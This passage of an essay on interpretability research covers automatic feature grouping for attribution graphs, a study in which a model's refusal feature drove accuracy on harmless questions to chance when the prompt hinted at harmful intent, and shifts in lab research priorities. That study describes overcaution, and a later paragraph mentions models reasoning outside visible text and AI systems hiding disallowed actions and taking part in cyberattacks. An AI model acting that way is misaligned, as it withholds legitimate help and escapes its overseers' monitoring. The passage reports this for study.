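Almost all the tests of automatic grouping used small models. Probe prompting and language-model grouping have results only for Gemma 2 2B. Chen and colleagues tested PIE on that model and on Llama 3.2 1B. ADAG's main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with some for Qwen3 32B. Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but that claim is about single neurons and doesn't show that a program can sort thousands of them into the steps behind one answer.

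No lab seems to have published attribution graphs of a frontier model in 2026. Anthropic's best-known graphs are still the ones Lindsey and colleagues made of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025.

A later Anthropic study also examined Haiku, using features without relying on a standard graph. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model 129 two-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to about chance (48.1%) when the prompt suggested that the user intended harm.

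The researchers found that harm-detection features interacted with a refusal feature and reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing only the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. This is stronger causal evidence than a change on one prompt because it covers a set of questions. A standard attribution graph would not show this mechanism because it holds attention fixed.

In 2026, Anthropic published work that includes tools simpler to read than a graph. One, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. A tool like this might find "Texas" on the Dallas prompt without anyone grouping features, but it wouldn't show which parts of the prompt led to "Texas" or how "Texas" led to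 "Austin".

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the previous year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, which is the aim behind circuit tracing. It now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

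Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks and attempts to hide disallowed actions, and people need to find out why.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they can solve directly, with experiments to measure their progress.

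Given these priorities, reliability matters more than price. Someone investigating a serious incident can spend two hours, or even two days, on a graph, so saving $50 of a researcher's time is a minor benefit. They need to know whether the groups are right and whether anything important is missing, but the published tests of automatic grouping provide much less evidence about this than about its price.
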